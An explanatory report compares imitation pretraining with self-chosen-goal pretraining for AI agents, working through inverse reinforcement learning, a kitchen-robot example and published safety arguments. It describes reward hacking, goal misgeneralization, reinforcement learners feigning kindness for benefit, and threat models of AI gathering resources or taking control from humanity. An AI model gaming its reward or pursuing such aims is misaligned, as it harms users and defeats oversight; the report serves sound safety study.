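# Self-chosen goals or human demonstrations: which pretraining gives AI agents safer and more predictable objectives?

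## Two ways to pretrain an agent, and what counts as its objective

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as moving a robot arm, clicking through a website, or writing and running code. Developers usually build one in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, gives the agent general abilities before anyone asks it to do a particular job. Most agents today learn in this stage by imitating what people wrote or did. In a smaller line of research, the agent instead proposes its own goals, practises reaching them by trial and error, and only later has to work out what a person wants. No known study directly tests which approach gives agents safer and more predictable objectives, so any answer has to draw on evidence that researchers gathered for other purposes.

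### One kitchen robot, trained both ways

The makers of a household kitchen robot could record a few hundred people washing up and putting things away, then train the robot to do what those people did. Or they could leave it in a practice kitchen with no recordings and no scores for useful work. The robot would pick a target arrangement, such as the blue cup on the second shelf with the cupboard door shut, try to produce it, learn from the attempt and pick another. After enough practice, it could produce every arrangement of the kitchen that its arm allows, including many that no person would want.

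Either way, the robot learns a policy, a rule that takes the current state (the situation as the robot's sensors and memory represent it) and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method, adds a reward, which is a number that the agent receives as it acts and learns to maximize over time.

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, uses no rewards. The robot adjusts its policy so that, in each recorded situation, the action the person took becomes more probable. It maximises the sum of $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the recorded pairs of state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, where $\pi$ is the policy. The sum does not represent why the person reached for the cup. Next-word prediction, which developers use to pretrain language models, has the same form: the state is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the demonstrator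 is whoever wrote the text. Behavioural cloning can work well, but *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) points to two known weaknesses. The policy can fit its demonstrations too closely, and it performs poorly in situations unlike the recorded ones. If nobody in the recordings knocked a cup into the sink, the robot has no example of what to do when that happens.

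The robot that practises needs a goal-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes any goal as an input alongside the state and acts to reach it. The robot also needs a rule for picking what to practise next, known as goal proposal. Wantlin and colleagues sort the existing rules into two families. Some use a second policy as an adversary that supplies the goals. Others estimate how often the agent has visited each state and use that to choose goals, typically to spread practice over everything the agent can reach. A simple version picks the least-visited states.

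Practice of this kind still uses a reward in the technical sense, but the goal defines it, and no person scores the robot for doing something useful. Wantlin and colleagues define the reward for an action under goal $g$ as $(1-\gamma)$ times the probability that the next state is $g$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes later moments count for less. The discounted sum of these rewards is the share of time the agent spends in the goal state. The full list of such shares, one for each state, is the policy's occupancy measure.

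An agent with "self-chosen" goals therefore still chooses within limits that people set. Designers write the proposal rule and fix the goal space, the set of things that can count as a goal. If a robot's state lists only the positions of objects, the robot can choose "cup on the shelf" as a goal but not "quiet enough not to wake the baby." Wantlin and colleagues let every state be a goal, and they argue that adding velocities or full camera observations to the state widens the range of possible goals, so that a goal can describe even a cooked recipe.

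### Three meanings of "objective"

The robot's "objective" can mean at least three things here, and arguments about safety often shift between these meanings.

One meaning of "objective" is the goal that somebody gives the agent. For example, the owner types "cups on the shelf", or an engineer passes the policy a target state. Anyone with access can read this goal, but it may be hard to predict what the agent will do with it.

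Another objective is the goal that the agent infers from a person. The owner moves six cups from the draining board to the shelf while the robot watches, and the robot has to estimate whether the aim was to store the cups, to clear the board, or to get at something underneath. Inverse reinforcement learning is the general problem of working out from behaviour which reward or goal a demonstrator was pursuing. Behaviour alone cannot identify the reward, because many different rewards would explain the same movements. The time someone spends on an activity also doesn't show how much they value it. Wantlin and colleagues give the example of a traveller who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding, but does not therefore enjoy flights twice as much as weddings.

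The remaining meaning covers the tendencies that training leaves in the agent, whatever goal it is pursuing. A robot that copied hurried people may slam cupboard doors. A robot that practised alone may treat a person in its path as another object to move, since its practice never taught it to treat people differently. Both examples are conjectures, because nobody wrote these tendencies down and people can find them only by observing the agent in many situations or examining its internal workings.

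A goal-conditioned policy takes an explicit goal as input, which helps with predictability because people can check what the goal is. Plain behavioural cloning has no such input, and any aims the agent has are spread through its habits. But it is easy to overrate the advantage of an explicit goal, because a target arrangement specifies only where the robot should end up, and the robot's learned tendencies determine how it gets there.

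An agent's success rate at reaching given goals measures its skill, and a record of what it did measures its behaviour. Neither identifies its objective without further work, since two robots that both shelve every cup in the test kitchen may act quite differently when a child is sitting on the counter.

### Safe and predictable are different properties

An objective is safe if pursuing it competently does not harm people or work against their intentions. Harm caused by a lack of skill does not make an objective unsafe; for example, a robot that drops a glass on its way to the right shelf may still have a good objective. An objective is predictable if people can correctly forecast it in situations outside the agent's training.

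An objective can be safe or predictable without being both. A robot that empties every cupboard onto the floor whenever it is alone has a predictable but bad objective. Another robot might be unpredictable but harmless, stacking plates by size in one house and by colour in the next for no reason anyone can find. Predictability is still useful when the objective is bad, because an owner who can predict the trouble can lock the cupboards or leave the robot switched off.

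People can also predict an agent's objective correctly and still get its actions wrong. The best-known case is AlphaGo, a program from the company now called Google DeepMind, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. In *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, the *Fortune* journalist Kahn (2026) recounts that every expert commentator took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for a mistake. The move turned out to be a key to winning. The commentators had misjudged it even though they knew exactly what AlphaGo was trained to achieve, so strange-looking behaviour is weak evidence of an unpredictable objective. The opposite mistake matters as much when an agent learned by imitation, because its behaviour will tend to look familiar and people may be tempted to assume that it has a familiar human aim.

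### How an objective can come to match what people want

An agent's objective can come to fit human intentions by inheritance, by inference or by specification.

An agent that learns by imitation inherits habits from the people it copies. People in the recordings put knives away with the blades covered and stop when somebody reaches across them, and a robot that copies them picks up both habits without anyone having to list them. This is the main safety attraction of human data, since nobody can list everything a considerate person does in a kitchen. The robot also picks up shortcuts, bad tempers and accidents, and language models pick up whatever else people have put into writing.

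The robot gets human data only after it has learned to produce any arrangement. It then watches its owner, estimates the goal behind what she did, and passes that estimate to its goal-conditioned policy. Contrastive IRL, the method that Wantlin and colleagues propose, does this from a single demonstration with no further training. Pretraining has given the robot no more reason to put the cup on the shelf than in the oven, so getting the owner's intention right depends entirely on one estimate, which may leave out what she took care to avoid.

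Specification means stating the objective outright, as a reward or a command. How well it works depends on how well the objective is stated. A poorly stated reward can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a robot that earns a point for each cup it shelves might keep taking cups down to shelve them again. Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Rich Sutton have proposed letting users' feedback shape the reward, which would combine specification with ongoing human correction.

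Goal misgeneralization is another failure, and it can occur even when the demonstrations are good or the reward is right. The agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. If the shelf stood to the left of the sink in every practice kitchen, the robot may have learned to carry cups to the left of the sink rather than to the shelf.

Developers combine these routes freely, and most language models inherit part of their objectives and have another part specified. An agent pretrained on self-chosen goals has nothing to inherit, so it depends on inference, specification or both. Much of the disagreement over the two kinds of pretraining is about whether the lack of inheritance is a serious loss. It is a large loss if human data mostly transmits considerate habits, but it may be a gain if the data mostly transmits human faults and gives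 people a false impression that they understand the agent.

### Why the question is live

Training still normally starts with imitation. According to Kahn, a language model first learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to follow. The second phase, post-training, includes some reinforcement learning, often with human evaluators who rate the model's answers, sometimes with just a thumbs up or thumbs down. Both phases depend on people, through what they have written and what they approve of. In robotics, according to Wantlin and colleagues, developers typically train robots either to copy human demonstrations or to maximise rewards that humans specify.

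The best-funded attempt to do otherwise is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company led by Silver, who headed reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo and several of its successors. He left DeepMind in January 2026. Silver argues that human knowledge constrains language models, and said on a DeepMind podcast in 2025, "We want to go beyond what humans know." Kahn illustrates this with move 37, which human evaluators of the kind used in post-training might have given a thumbs down. The example supports an argument about capability, but it also raises a safety concern, because evaluators who cannot tell a brilliant move from a blunder may not be able to tell it from a harmful one either. Most of what people want from an agent has no final score like the one that settled the matter in Go.

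Investors have funded the idea. In April 2026 Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest ever seed round (a company's first major funding), according to Kahn (2026), *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The state-owned British Business Bank put in $20 million, and IFA Magazine's *British Business Bank and Sovereign AI invest into AI superintelligence company* lists Sequoia, Lightspeed, NVIDIA and Google among the other investors. The UK government's venture fund, Sovereign AI, also took a stake. It has not disclosed the amount, but its investments typically run from about £1 million to £10 million. It also offers the startups it supports access to the country's largest AI supercomputers and help with visas (Sovereign AI, 2026). In June Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing infrastructure, as announced in PR Newswire's *Ineffable Intelligence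 Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026).

Kahn reported that Ineffable took on six people in September and calls them cofounders. Four are former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's: Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki, Lasse Espeholt and Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning. The others are Alexandre Laterre, former head of research at the AI company InstaDeep, and Heather Gorham, a former partner at Flying Fish, one of Ineffable's first investors.

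Like Silver, Sutton is pursuing this approach. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

Silver's stated aim for Ineffable, as a person familiar with his thinking told Kahn, is "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Superintelligence here means AI smarter than any human. Sources differ on how little human data the company will use. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes the approach as "No pre-training. No imitation". The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* refers to systems that do not train "only" on existing data, which leaves room for some. The difference matters because even a modest amount of human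 data could make inheritance possible again.

An agent that learns without human data also does not necessarily choose its own goals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Kahn explains it, the agent maximises a reward set by the person training it. Sequoia Capital writes of an agent that learns in "a world built to teach it", which somebody has to build. If Ineffable's engineers also set the rewards, they will be specifying the agents' objectives, and the obvious hazard is reward hacking. If the agents propose their own goals, somebody will still have to connect those goals to what people want. When they announced the investment, neither Sovereign AI nor the UK government addressed how the company would do that.

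## What a demonstration reveals about what a person wants

An agent trained only on its own goals still has to learn what people want it to do. With contrastive IRL, it infers this from one demonstration. Wantlin and colleagues defend this approach partly by criticising the alternative, pretraining on human data. If their criticism is right, human data can mislead an agent about what people want, and collecting more of it will not help.

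### Two claims about human data

In the abstract of the first version of their paper, from October 2025, Wantlin and colleagues claim that learning from human data gives a model a useful bias towards the sorts of tasks people care about. They also claim that using such a model on a new task relies on a faulty tacit assumption that people spend most of their time in the states they value most. Their counterexample is a traveller whose flight took twice as long as the wedding she was flying to.

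Either claim could be true without the other. A library of recorded songs contains a lot of information about what listeners like, even if the musicians spent far more hours on scales than on songs. Video of their practice room would mostly show scales. The complaint therefore matters more for data that record how people spend their time than for data that record what they chose to keep.

Wantlin and colleagues left the complaint about time out of the abstract of the version they published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In the new abstract, they claim only that earlier methods with a similar structure may fail to infer the correct reward. In the body of the paper, they now attribute a faulty assumption to particular methods that infer rewards from where a demonstrator went. This wording fits the evidence better, since the proof behind it concerns one of those methods and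 not human data in general.

### A world where counting visits fails

The proof is about forward-backward representations, a technique for pretraining an agent without rewards. *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to imitate people with it. The agent first learns two functions from a fixed dataset of exploratory experience. The forward function $F$ summarises where a policy will lead from a given state and action. The backward function $B$ turns each state into a list of numbers. Together they approximate the discounted time that each policy in a large family spends in each state.

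This lets the agent switch between tasks very quickly, with no further training. Given any reward function, the agent averages $B(s)$ over its stored states, weighting each state by its reward. The resulting vector $z$ selects a policy close to optimal for that reward function.

A demonstration doesn't include a reward, so the imitator has to construct one. The simplest rule that Pirotta and colleagues describe assigns a reward to every state the demonstrator visited, and $z$ is then the average of $B$ over the demonstration.

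Wantlin and colleagues prove that this rule can fail, using a world with two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. It may help to picture $s_1$ as a hallway and $s_2$ as the garden behind a stiff door. Action $a_1$ means staying in the hallway. Action $a_2$ means pushing the door, which opens half the time, and anyone who reaches the garden stays there for good. The demonstrator starts in the hallway and always pushes, so the chance that she is still indoors halves with every step. The hallway's share of her discounted time is

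$$(1-\gamma)\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{2}+\frac{\gamma^2}{4}+\cdots\right)=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma/2}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.5, the hallway's share is 2/3 and the garden's is 1/3. If the agent treats these shares as rewards, the hallway is worth twice as much as the garden. The best policy is then to stay in the hallway, even though the demonstrator was trying to get outside and never chose to stay. The same happens with any discount factor below 2/3.

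Developers normally use discount factors much closer to 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the hallway's share drops to 2% and the rule gives the right answer. But the mistake returns if the door is stiff enough. If each push opens the door with probability $p$, the hallway gets the larger share whenever $p < (1-\gamma)/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this happens when the door opens on fewer than about one push in a hundred.

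The rule in Pirotta and colleagues' paper has no discount. It gives every recorded state the same weight, so its result depends on how long the recording runs. Suppose the door opens one time in ten and the recording lasts ten steps. On average, the demonstrator will be in the hallway for nearly six of them, and the rule will again favour staying. In a long enough recording, she spends most of her time in the garden and the problem goes away. The rule therefore fails when a goal takes a long time to reach compared with how long the recording shows the demonstrator enjoying it, as with the wedding and many other things people work hard for.

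### Correcting for how hard a goal is to reach

The mistake comes from ignoring what else the demonstrator could have done. If the traveller had wanted to be in the air, she could have taken a longer flight, or another one straight afterwards. Wantlin and colleagues build this into their method with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The probability that a demonstration $\tau$ was aimed at goal $g$ is

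$$P(g \mid \tau) \;\propto\; p(g)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t) - \log Z_g\Big).$$

The sum is the reward that the demonstration would have collected if $g$ had been the goal. The goal prior, $p(g)$, is how likely each goal was before the demonstration. The partition function, $Z_g$, adds up the exponential of the reward for $g$ over every course of action open to the demonstrator, weighted by how likely the environment makes each outcome. It is large when reward for $g$ is easy to get. Subtracting its logarithm means that a demonstration counts as evidence for a goal only if it served that goal better than most other courses of action would have.

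The formula also assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational, meaning she is more likely to take actions that serve her goal but sometimes takes others at random. A number called the temperature sets how random her actions are.

The hallway example is small enough to work out by hand. The figures below are this report's own, because Wantlin and colleagues give no worked example of the formula. They cover a single step, in which the demonstrator pushes the door, with a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.5. At that discount, an action's reward is half its chance of leading to the goal state, and $Z_g$ is the sum of the exponentials of the two rewards.

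| Possible goal | Reward for staying | Reward for pushing | $Z_g$ | Probability of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway ($s_1$) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.93 | 0.44 |
| Garden ($s_2$) | 0 | 0.25 | 2.28 | 0.56 |

Pushing earns the same reward, 0.25, under both goals, because the door opens half the time, so only $Z_g$ distinguishes them. Pushing was the best option for someone who wanted the garden, but someone who wanted to be in the hallway had a better one. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the garden now has a probability of 0.56.

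One push supports only a weak conclusion, and its strength depends heavily on the temperature. Wantlin and colleagues set the temperature to 0.00001 in their experiments. The formula divides rewards by the temperature, so a gap of 0.25 between two actions becomes a gap of 25,000 in the exponent. A single push would then make it almost certain that the demonstrator wanted the garden. But this certainty comes entirely from assuming that she almost always takes the action that best serves her goal. The formula would give the same result if she had stumbled against the door. Contrastive IRL approximates the calculation with a trained model, so the probabilities it produces may be less extreme.

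### Where the goal prior comes from

Now suppose that most people in this house like the hallway, and only one in five wants to go outside. With a prior of 0.2 on the garden, the same push raises its probability to 0.24, so the agent would still guess the hallway. If each push counts as a separate choice, it would take six in a row to make the garden the more likely goal.

The prior can therefore determine which goals are inferred even when $Z_g$ is exactly right. The main theoretical result of Wantlin and colleagues is that contrastive IRL is consistent, meaning that it infers the correct distribution over the demonstrator's goals. Their proof assumes that a single prior $p(g)$ describes both the goals demonstrators pursue and the goals the agent's model was trained on, but it does not show how to obtain such a prior.

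There are no demonstrators during pretraining, so the agent learns to infer goals from its own attempts. Its prior is in effect the mixture of goals it happened to practise. Contrastive IRL proposes the states the agent has visited least, which is a sensible way to explore but a poor guide to what people want. If the kitchen robot's owner carries a cup towards a corner that has both the shelf and the oven, the robot will treat the two as equally likely goals.

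The goal space also acts as a prior, and a stricter one, because any goal outside it, such as keeping quiet, has zero probability whatever the demonstration looks like. Wantlin and colleagues acknowledge that not every reward amounts to reaching a state. They also write that judging how well their method applies in safety-critical settings or around people requires further research.

People's recordings and writing contain a great deal of evidence about which goals are common, which is what $p(g)$ is supposed to represent. Researchers who pretrain agents without rewards have also needed this kind of evidence. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2024), from Meta, notes that the objectives used in such training can be poorly correlated with the tasks people later set, so its algorithm steers the agent towards imitating trajectories from unlabelled behaviour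 data. The aim was better performance, but an agent that leans towards what people do also has a better starting point for guessing what they want.

Practice has the advantage of teaching the agent how hard things are. A robot that has tried to open every cupboard has first-hand evidence about $Z_g$, while a model that has only watched people may never see the easy options they turned down. Because each kind of pretraining is strong on a different part of the formula, one could combine them by letting the agent practise freely and then estimating the goal prior from human data. That would give up the idea of using no human data, but only when the agent has to decide what people want.

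### How far the proof reaches

The two-state proof shows that one imitation rule fails in at least one world. It was not meant to measure how often the rule fails in practice, and there is reason to think that rate varies a lot.

In Pirotta and colleagues' version of the rule, the reward for a state is the demonstrator's share of visits divided by the share of visits in the stored training data. The proof simplifies this slightly by using only the demonstrator's share, which amounts to assuming that the training data cover both states equally. Suppose instead that the earlier exploration spent 80% of its time in the hallway because the door is stiff. The hallway then gets a reward of 0.83 (2/3 divided by 0.8) and the garden gets 1.67 (1/3 divided by 0.2), so the rule correctly gives the garden the higher reward. The division roughly corrects for difficulty, because states that are hard to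 reach tend to be rare in the data. It stops working when exploration covers all states evenly, and many goal-proposal rules are designed to produce even coverage.

Forward-backward representations also don't require anyone to turn visits into rewards. Pirotta and colleagues describe a cloning rule that selects the policy most likely to produce the demonstrator's actions. In the hallway, it would select the policy that pushes. Another of their rules looks for a policy that spends the same share of its time in each state as the demonstrator did. A policy that stays put spends all of its time in the hallway, while one that pushes spends two thirds of its time there, as the demonstrator did, so this rule also selects pushing. In this example, the agent goes wrong when it tries to maximise time in the places where the demonstrator spent most of hers, but not when it copies how she divided her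 time.

Matching how often a demonstrator visits each state can still lose information about their behavior. Pirotta and colleagues give the example of one policy that constantly swaps between two states and another that never moves. Both policies spend the same amount of time in each state when averaged over the two starting states. Pirotta and colleagues therefore compare visits separately for each starting state along the demonstration.

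The experiments suggest that the faulty assumption is sometimes nearly true. On simulated control tasks with one demonstration each, the rule that rewards visited states earned an average of 68.8% of the expert's return, compared with 68.2% for the cloning rule and 50.9% for matching the features of visited states. An expert running at a steady speed spends almost the whole recording doing what earns the reward, so counting visits does little harm. These scores measure skill at collecting a known reward, not whether an agent identified the right goal when time spent in a state does not reflect its value.

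More recent work does not always use the rule that the proof refutes. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) uses as its main baseline a version of forward-backward imitation that matches the expert's actions. This version never infers a reward from visits, so the proof does not apply to it.

The proof does not apply to behavioural cloning or next-word prediction either. An agent that cloned the traveller would fly for six hours and go to the wedding because she did, but nothing in its training would push it to book longer flights. A model that predicts what people do under known goals already takes difficulty into account, because its probabilities for the available actions must add up to 1, which has the same effect as dividing by $Z_g$. One can then use Bayes' rule to infer goals correctly from the model's predictions, provided that those predictions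 and the prior are good.

So the October 2025 abstract extends the complaint to language models without support from the proof, which is about a robot that counts visits. A weaker version of the complaint might still be right. When a user makes a vague request, a model trained on human text will tend towards the most common continuation, and what people commonly do is not always what they would like done. Someone who asks an agent to "deal with" her inbox may get the hurried one-line replies that fill most inboxes. But text differs from a log of how people spend their hours, because people often write down why they did things. A model that has read many accounts of flying somewhere for a wedding has plenty of evidence that the flight was only a means of getting there. Whether language models actually mistake frequency for preference is an empirical question.

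### What behaviour alone cannot settle

People are not reliably good at getting what they want, and this deeper problem would remain even with a perfect prior and a perfect estimate of difficulty. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. The paper makes the observer's task easier by assuming that it already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

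It still cannot work out what she wants. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot puts six cups on the shelf. She may want them there, she may want nothing and simply move in this way, or she may hate having cups on the shelf and always choose the worst way to avoid it. All three explanations fit everything she has done and will ever do.

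Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, and much of the paper is about why. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given explanation. The silly explanations are about as short as possible because they contain little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation is longer because it must also specify the person's biases. For example, people will pay different amounts for the same goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a preference from its opposite, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and barely changes the program's length.

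The result about opposites holds for any reasonable programming language, although nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable". But the claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. They don't think the situation is hopeless, because people often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and argue that designers have to build some of them in.

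Contrastive IRL makes such a normative assumption: that the demonstrator is noisily rational. This rules out an owner who wants to keep cups off shelves but always fails, and it is probably accurate enough for moving cups. It would work less well for an owner who means to scrub the pan every evening but leaves it to soak until morning. Because she fails in the same way each time, more demonstrations would only make the robot more confident that she likes leaving the pan to soak.

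Human text may help here, because it is full of people explaining what they meant to do and calling each other lazy, hasty or confused. An imitation-trained agent can learn these judgements, whereas an agent that practised alone has never encountered them. This is an advantage, but it does not get around the result, because speech is also behaviour, and treating what people say about their wishes as mostly true is another normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

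### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No designer will have a perfect model of how people turn wishes into actions, so it matters how much error an inference method can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) answered this for the three most widely used models. In the first, the demonstrator always acts optimally. In the Boltzmann model, better actions are exponentially more likely. In the maximal causal entropy model, which belongs to the same family as the one in contrastive IRL, the demonstrator trades off reward against randomness.

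Skalse and Abate asked when an observer with the wrong model of the demonstrator would still learn a reward that ranks all policies in the right order. The optimality model tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong temperature, and the entropy model tolerates a wrong weight on randomness, but neither tolerates any other error. If the observer only needs to know which policies are best, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more error and works as long as the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other.

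These results describe what an observer learns from unlimited data. With a single demonstration, the temperature matters again because it determines how much the agent infers from one odd movement.

None of the standard models can guarantee a correct inference about what a demonstrator wants if the observer is wrong about her discount factor or about how the environment works. Both mistakes are easy to make in a kitchen. An owner in a hurry may leave the cups on the near shelf although she would rather have them in the far cupboard. A robot that assumes she is patient will conclude that she prefers the shelf. A robot that doesn't know the cupboard door sticks will draw the same wrong conclusion.

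Skalse and Abate point out that their negative results can fail when the possible rewards are limited in advance, which may help contrastive IRL. For instance, if a reward can only ever attach to a single transition between states, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best, so being wrong about it does no harm. Contrastive IRL allows a similarly narrow set of rewards, only those for reaching a goal state. This restriction may let it avoid some of these errors, but it also leaves out people like the hurried owner, who cares about two places for the cups and about her time.

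Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a very mild error in the model of the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. They replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions, which is zero exactly when two rewards rank every policy in the same order. Their finding suggests that they were too optimistic in the 2022 paper, where they expected an observer who was only slightly wrong about the discount factor or the environment to learn roughly the right reward. This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often such large errors occur with real people.

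Errors about the environment can grow in a similar way. Agrawal and colleagues prove a limit on how far the demonstrator's occupancy measure can shift when the environment changes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a change of 0.001 in the probabilities of each transition allows a shift of up to about 0.1. Their method prepares the agent for the worst change within a set range when it interprets the demonstration. In their simulations, this made imitation considerably more robust to changes in the environment without changing the pretraining. They tested how well the agent copied the behaviour, but not whether it had understood the purpose.

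Much of the literature has the same gap. Skalse and Abate explain that when researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to copy behaviour, a wrong reward is fine as long as the copy is good, but when they use it to find out what someone wants, the reward itself has to be right. A robot that reproduces its owner's evening routine perfectly may still have inferred the wrong purpose for it, and the error won't show until her circumstances change, for example when she moves house.

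### What people leave behind

Besides demonstrations, the state of people's surroundings is evidence of what they want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that an agent can learn something about preferences before anyone shows it anything, because people have usually been arranging the place to suit themselves. If a vase is intact in the middle of a busy room, somebody has probably been taking care to walk around it. The paper's algorithm estimates what people would have done in the past if they were pursuing each possible reward, and favours the rewards that make the room's present state likely.

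Like the assumption that Wantlin and colleagues reject, the algorithm treats the way things usually are as a sign of what people value, but it also takes into account how easily things could have been otherwise. The vase is informative because it would have been broken long ago if nobody cared. Dust on top of a cupboard has been there just as long, but dust settles without anyone's help, so it doesn't show that anyone wants it there. The method still relies on a model of how people act and on knowing how the environment works, so it is exposed to the errors that Skalse and Abate describe. It was also tested only in small simulated worlds.

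The idea is especially useful for learning what people want to avoid, which a single goal state leaves out. It also weakens the claim that an agent without human data starts with no information about what people want, as long as the agent practises somewhere people have lived and records the state the place was in at the start. Ordinary goal-proposal methods keep no such record. A rule that favours rarely visited states gives a robot a reason to break the vase early on, since it has not yet seen the room with a broken vase. A simulated room will contain evidence of people's preferences only if the engineers put it there.

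## The safety arguments for and against imitation

An agent that correctly infers what its owner wants can still do harm while pursuing it, or adopt aims that nobody gave it. Researchers disagree about which kind of pretraining makes this more likely. Their arguments mostly concern agents far more capable than a kitchen robot, and often the worst case, in which AI takes control from humanity. Most of these systems do not exist yet, so the researchers' conclusions depend heavily on their premises.

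### A good imitator does what people do

The simplest argument for imitation comes from Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. It runs as follows:

1. An advanced learner trained to be indistinguishable from people will probably imitate them well.
2. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
3. Very few people who had such control would accept human extinction.
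4. A learner that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one.

They conclude that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They add that, because training pushes the learner towards a safe target, anyone who predicts disaster should have to justify every step that would lead to it.

The conclusion covers only threats to everyone's life, and an objective can be very unsafe without posing one. People lie, steal and start wars, and a perfect imitator could do the same without contradicting any of the argument's premises. The argument also concerns learners that already imitate well, but policies trained by behavioural cloning tend to do badly in unfamiliar situations.

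Another difficulty is that a company can run a million copies of one imitator day and night, which has no human precedent. Even if each copy behaved as a person would in its place, the copies together might do something no person has done. The second premise is about individuals, so it supports few conclusions about how the copies would behave collectively.

Even so, the argument gives a reason to expect some limits on an agent's behaviour that nobody had to write down. Cohen and Hutter see no such limits in reinforcement learning agents that plan long-term, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They want regulators to restrict those agents and treat imitators more lightly.

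An agent pretrained on self-chosen goals is on the competent side of that line, because its practice rewards reaching the goal by any route that works. Whether it plans over the long term depends on its discount factor. At 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, so a kitchen robot that makes ten decisions a second plans barely a minute ahead. An agent that ran a business would need to plan much further ahead.

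### Watching people without caring about them

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives a different reason to value imitation. He works on making reinforcement learning agents care about people, and thinks nobody yet knows how to do it.

Byrnes starts from what an observer learns by watching someone. Suppose you see Ahmed standing in a queue, and a few minutes later he gets an ice cream. You learn that queueing is possible and what it leads to, but this gives you a reason to join the queue only if you already wanted ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to copy others, especially those they admire, but Byrnes attributes that to innate social drives. A reinforcement learner without such drives would learn only the facts. It could understand that a person is in distress and have no motive to help.

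Language-model pretraining makes a model copy human behaviour directly. When the next letter in a training text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. The model doesn't need a goal of imitating people. Byrnes concludes that when a language model acts kindly, its behaviour is some evidence that it is harmless, because the behaviour comes from people and most people's kindness is genuine. The same behaviour from a powerful reinforcement learner would be no evidence of harmlessness, since it might act kindly only because it benefits from doing so.

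One objection is that imitation also turns people's cruelty into behaviour. Which tendencies language models take from human text is an empirical question. Byrnes adds his own caveats, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and training that rewards performance. In April 2025 he thought that language models owed most of their abilities to pretraining, but to the extent that reinforcement learning contributed, he saw "small-but-increasing amounts of sociopathic behavior". His account implies that the protection weakens as developers use more reinforcement learning.

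His point about observation also applies to an agent pretrained on self-chosen goals. In contrastive IRL, though, the designers have built in the step from estimating what the owner wants to pursuing it, so the robot doesn't need to care about her to act on the estimate. But it pursues only what the estimate contains. If she shelved six cups while the cat was out of the room, the robot's goal concerns only cups, and it has no reason to slow down for the cat.

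### A slightly wrong copy of a planner

People plan, so a good imitator may have to learn something like planning. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries about what happens if it learns this slightly wrong. A flexible model biased towards simple explanations should approximate the process behind human decisions, but it probably won't match that process exactly. A person might plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the model might copy the planning without the limit. It could then pursue ordinary human aims more thoroughly than any human would, including by gathering resources and removing obstacles.

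Krueger is unsure how much this matters, because small mistakes might be harmless and designers might be able to rule out models that plan. He also notes that the person may have information that the model lacks. For example, if an owner leaves a cup on the counter because the doorbell rang, a robot with no microphone can't infer why.

Cohen and Hutter respond to a stronger version of this worry: "do X optimally" is a simpler idea than "do X as a person would", so a model biased towards simplicity will learn to act optimally. They reply that the model has to explain all of its training data, and a theory that people act like people nearly everywhere but like perfect planners in a few special contexts would be oddly complicated. Nor has anyone in the data ever behaved optimally in the dangerous sense. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is working hard, but is not seizing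 the world's resources to make sure the paper is good. They argue that an advanced learner will make a small change to its model if doing so fits the data better.

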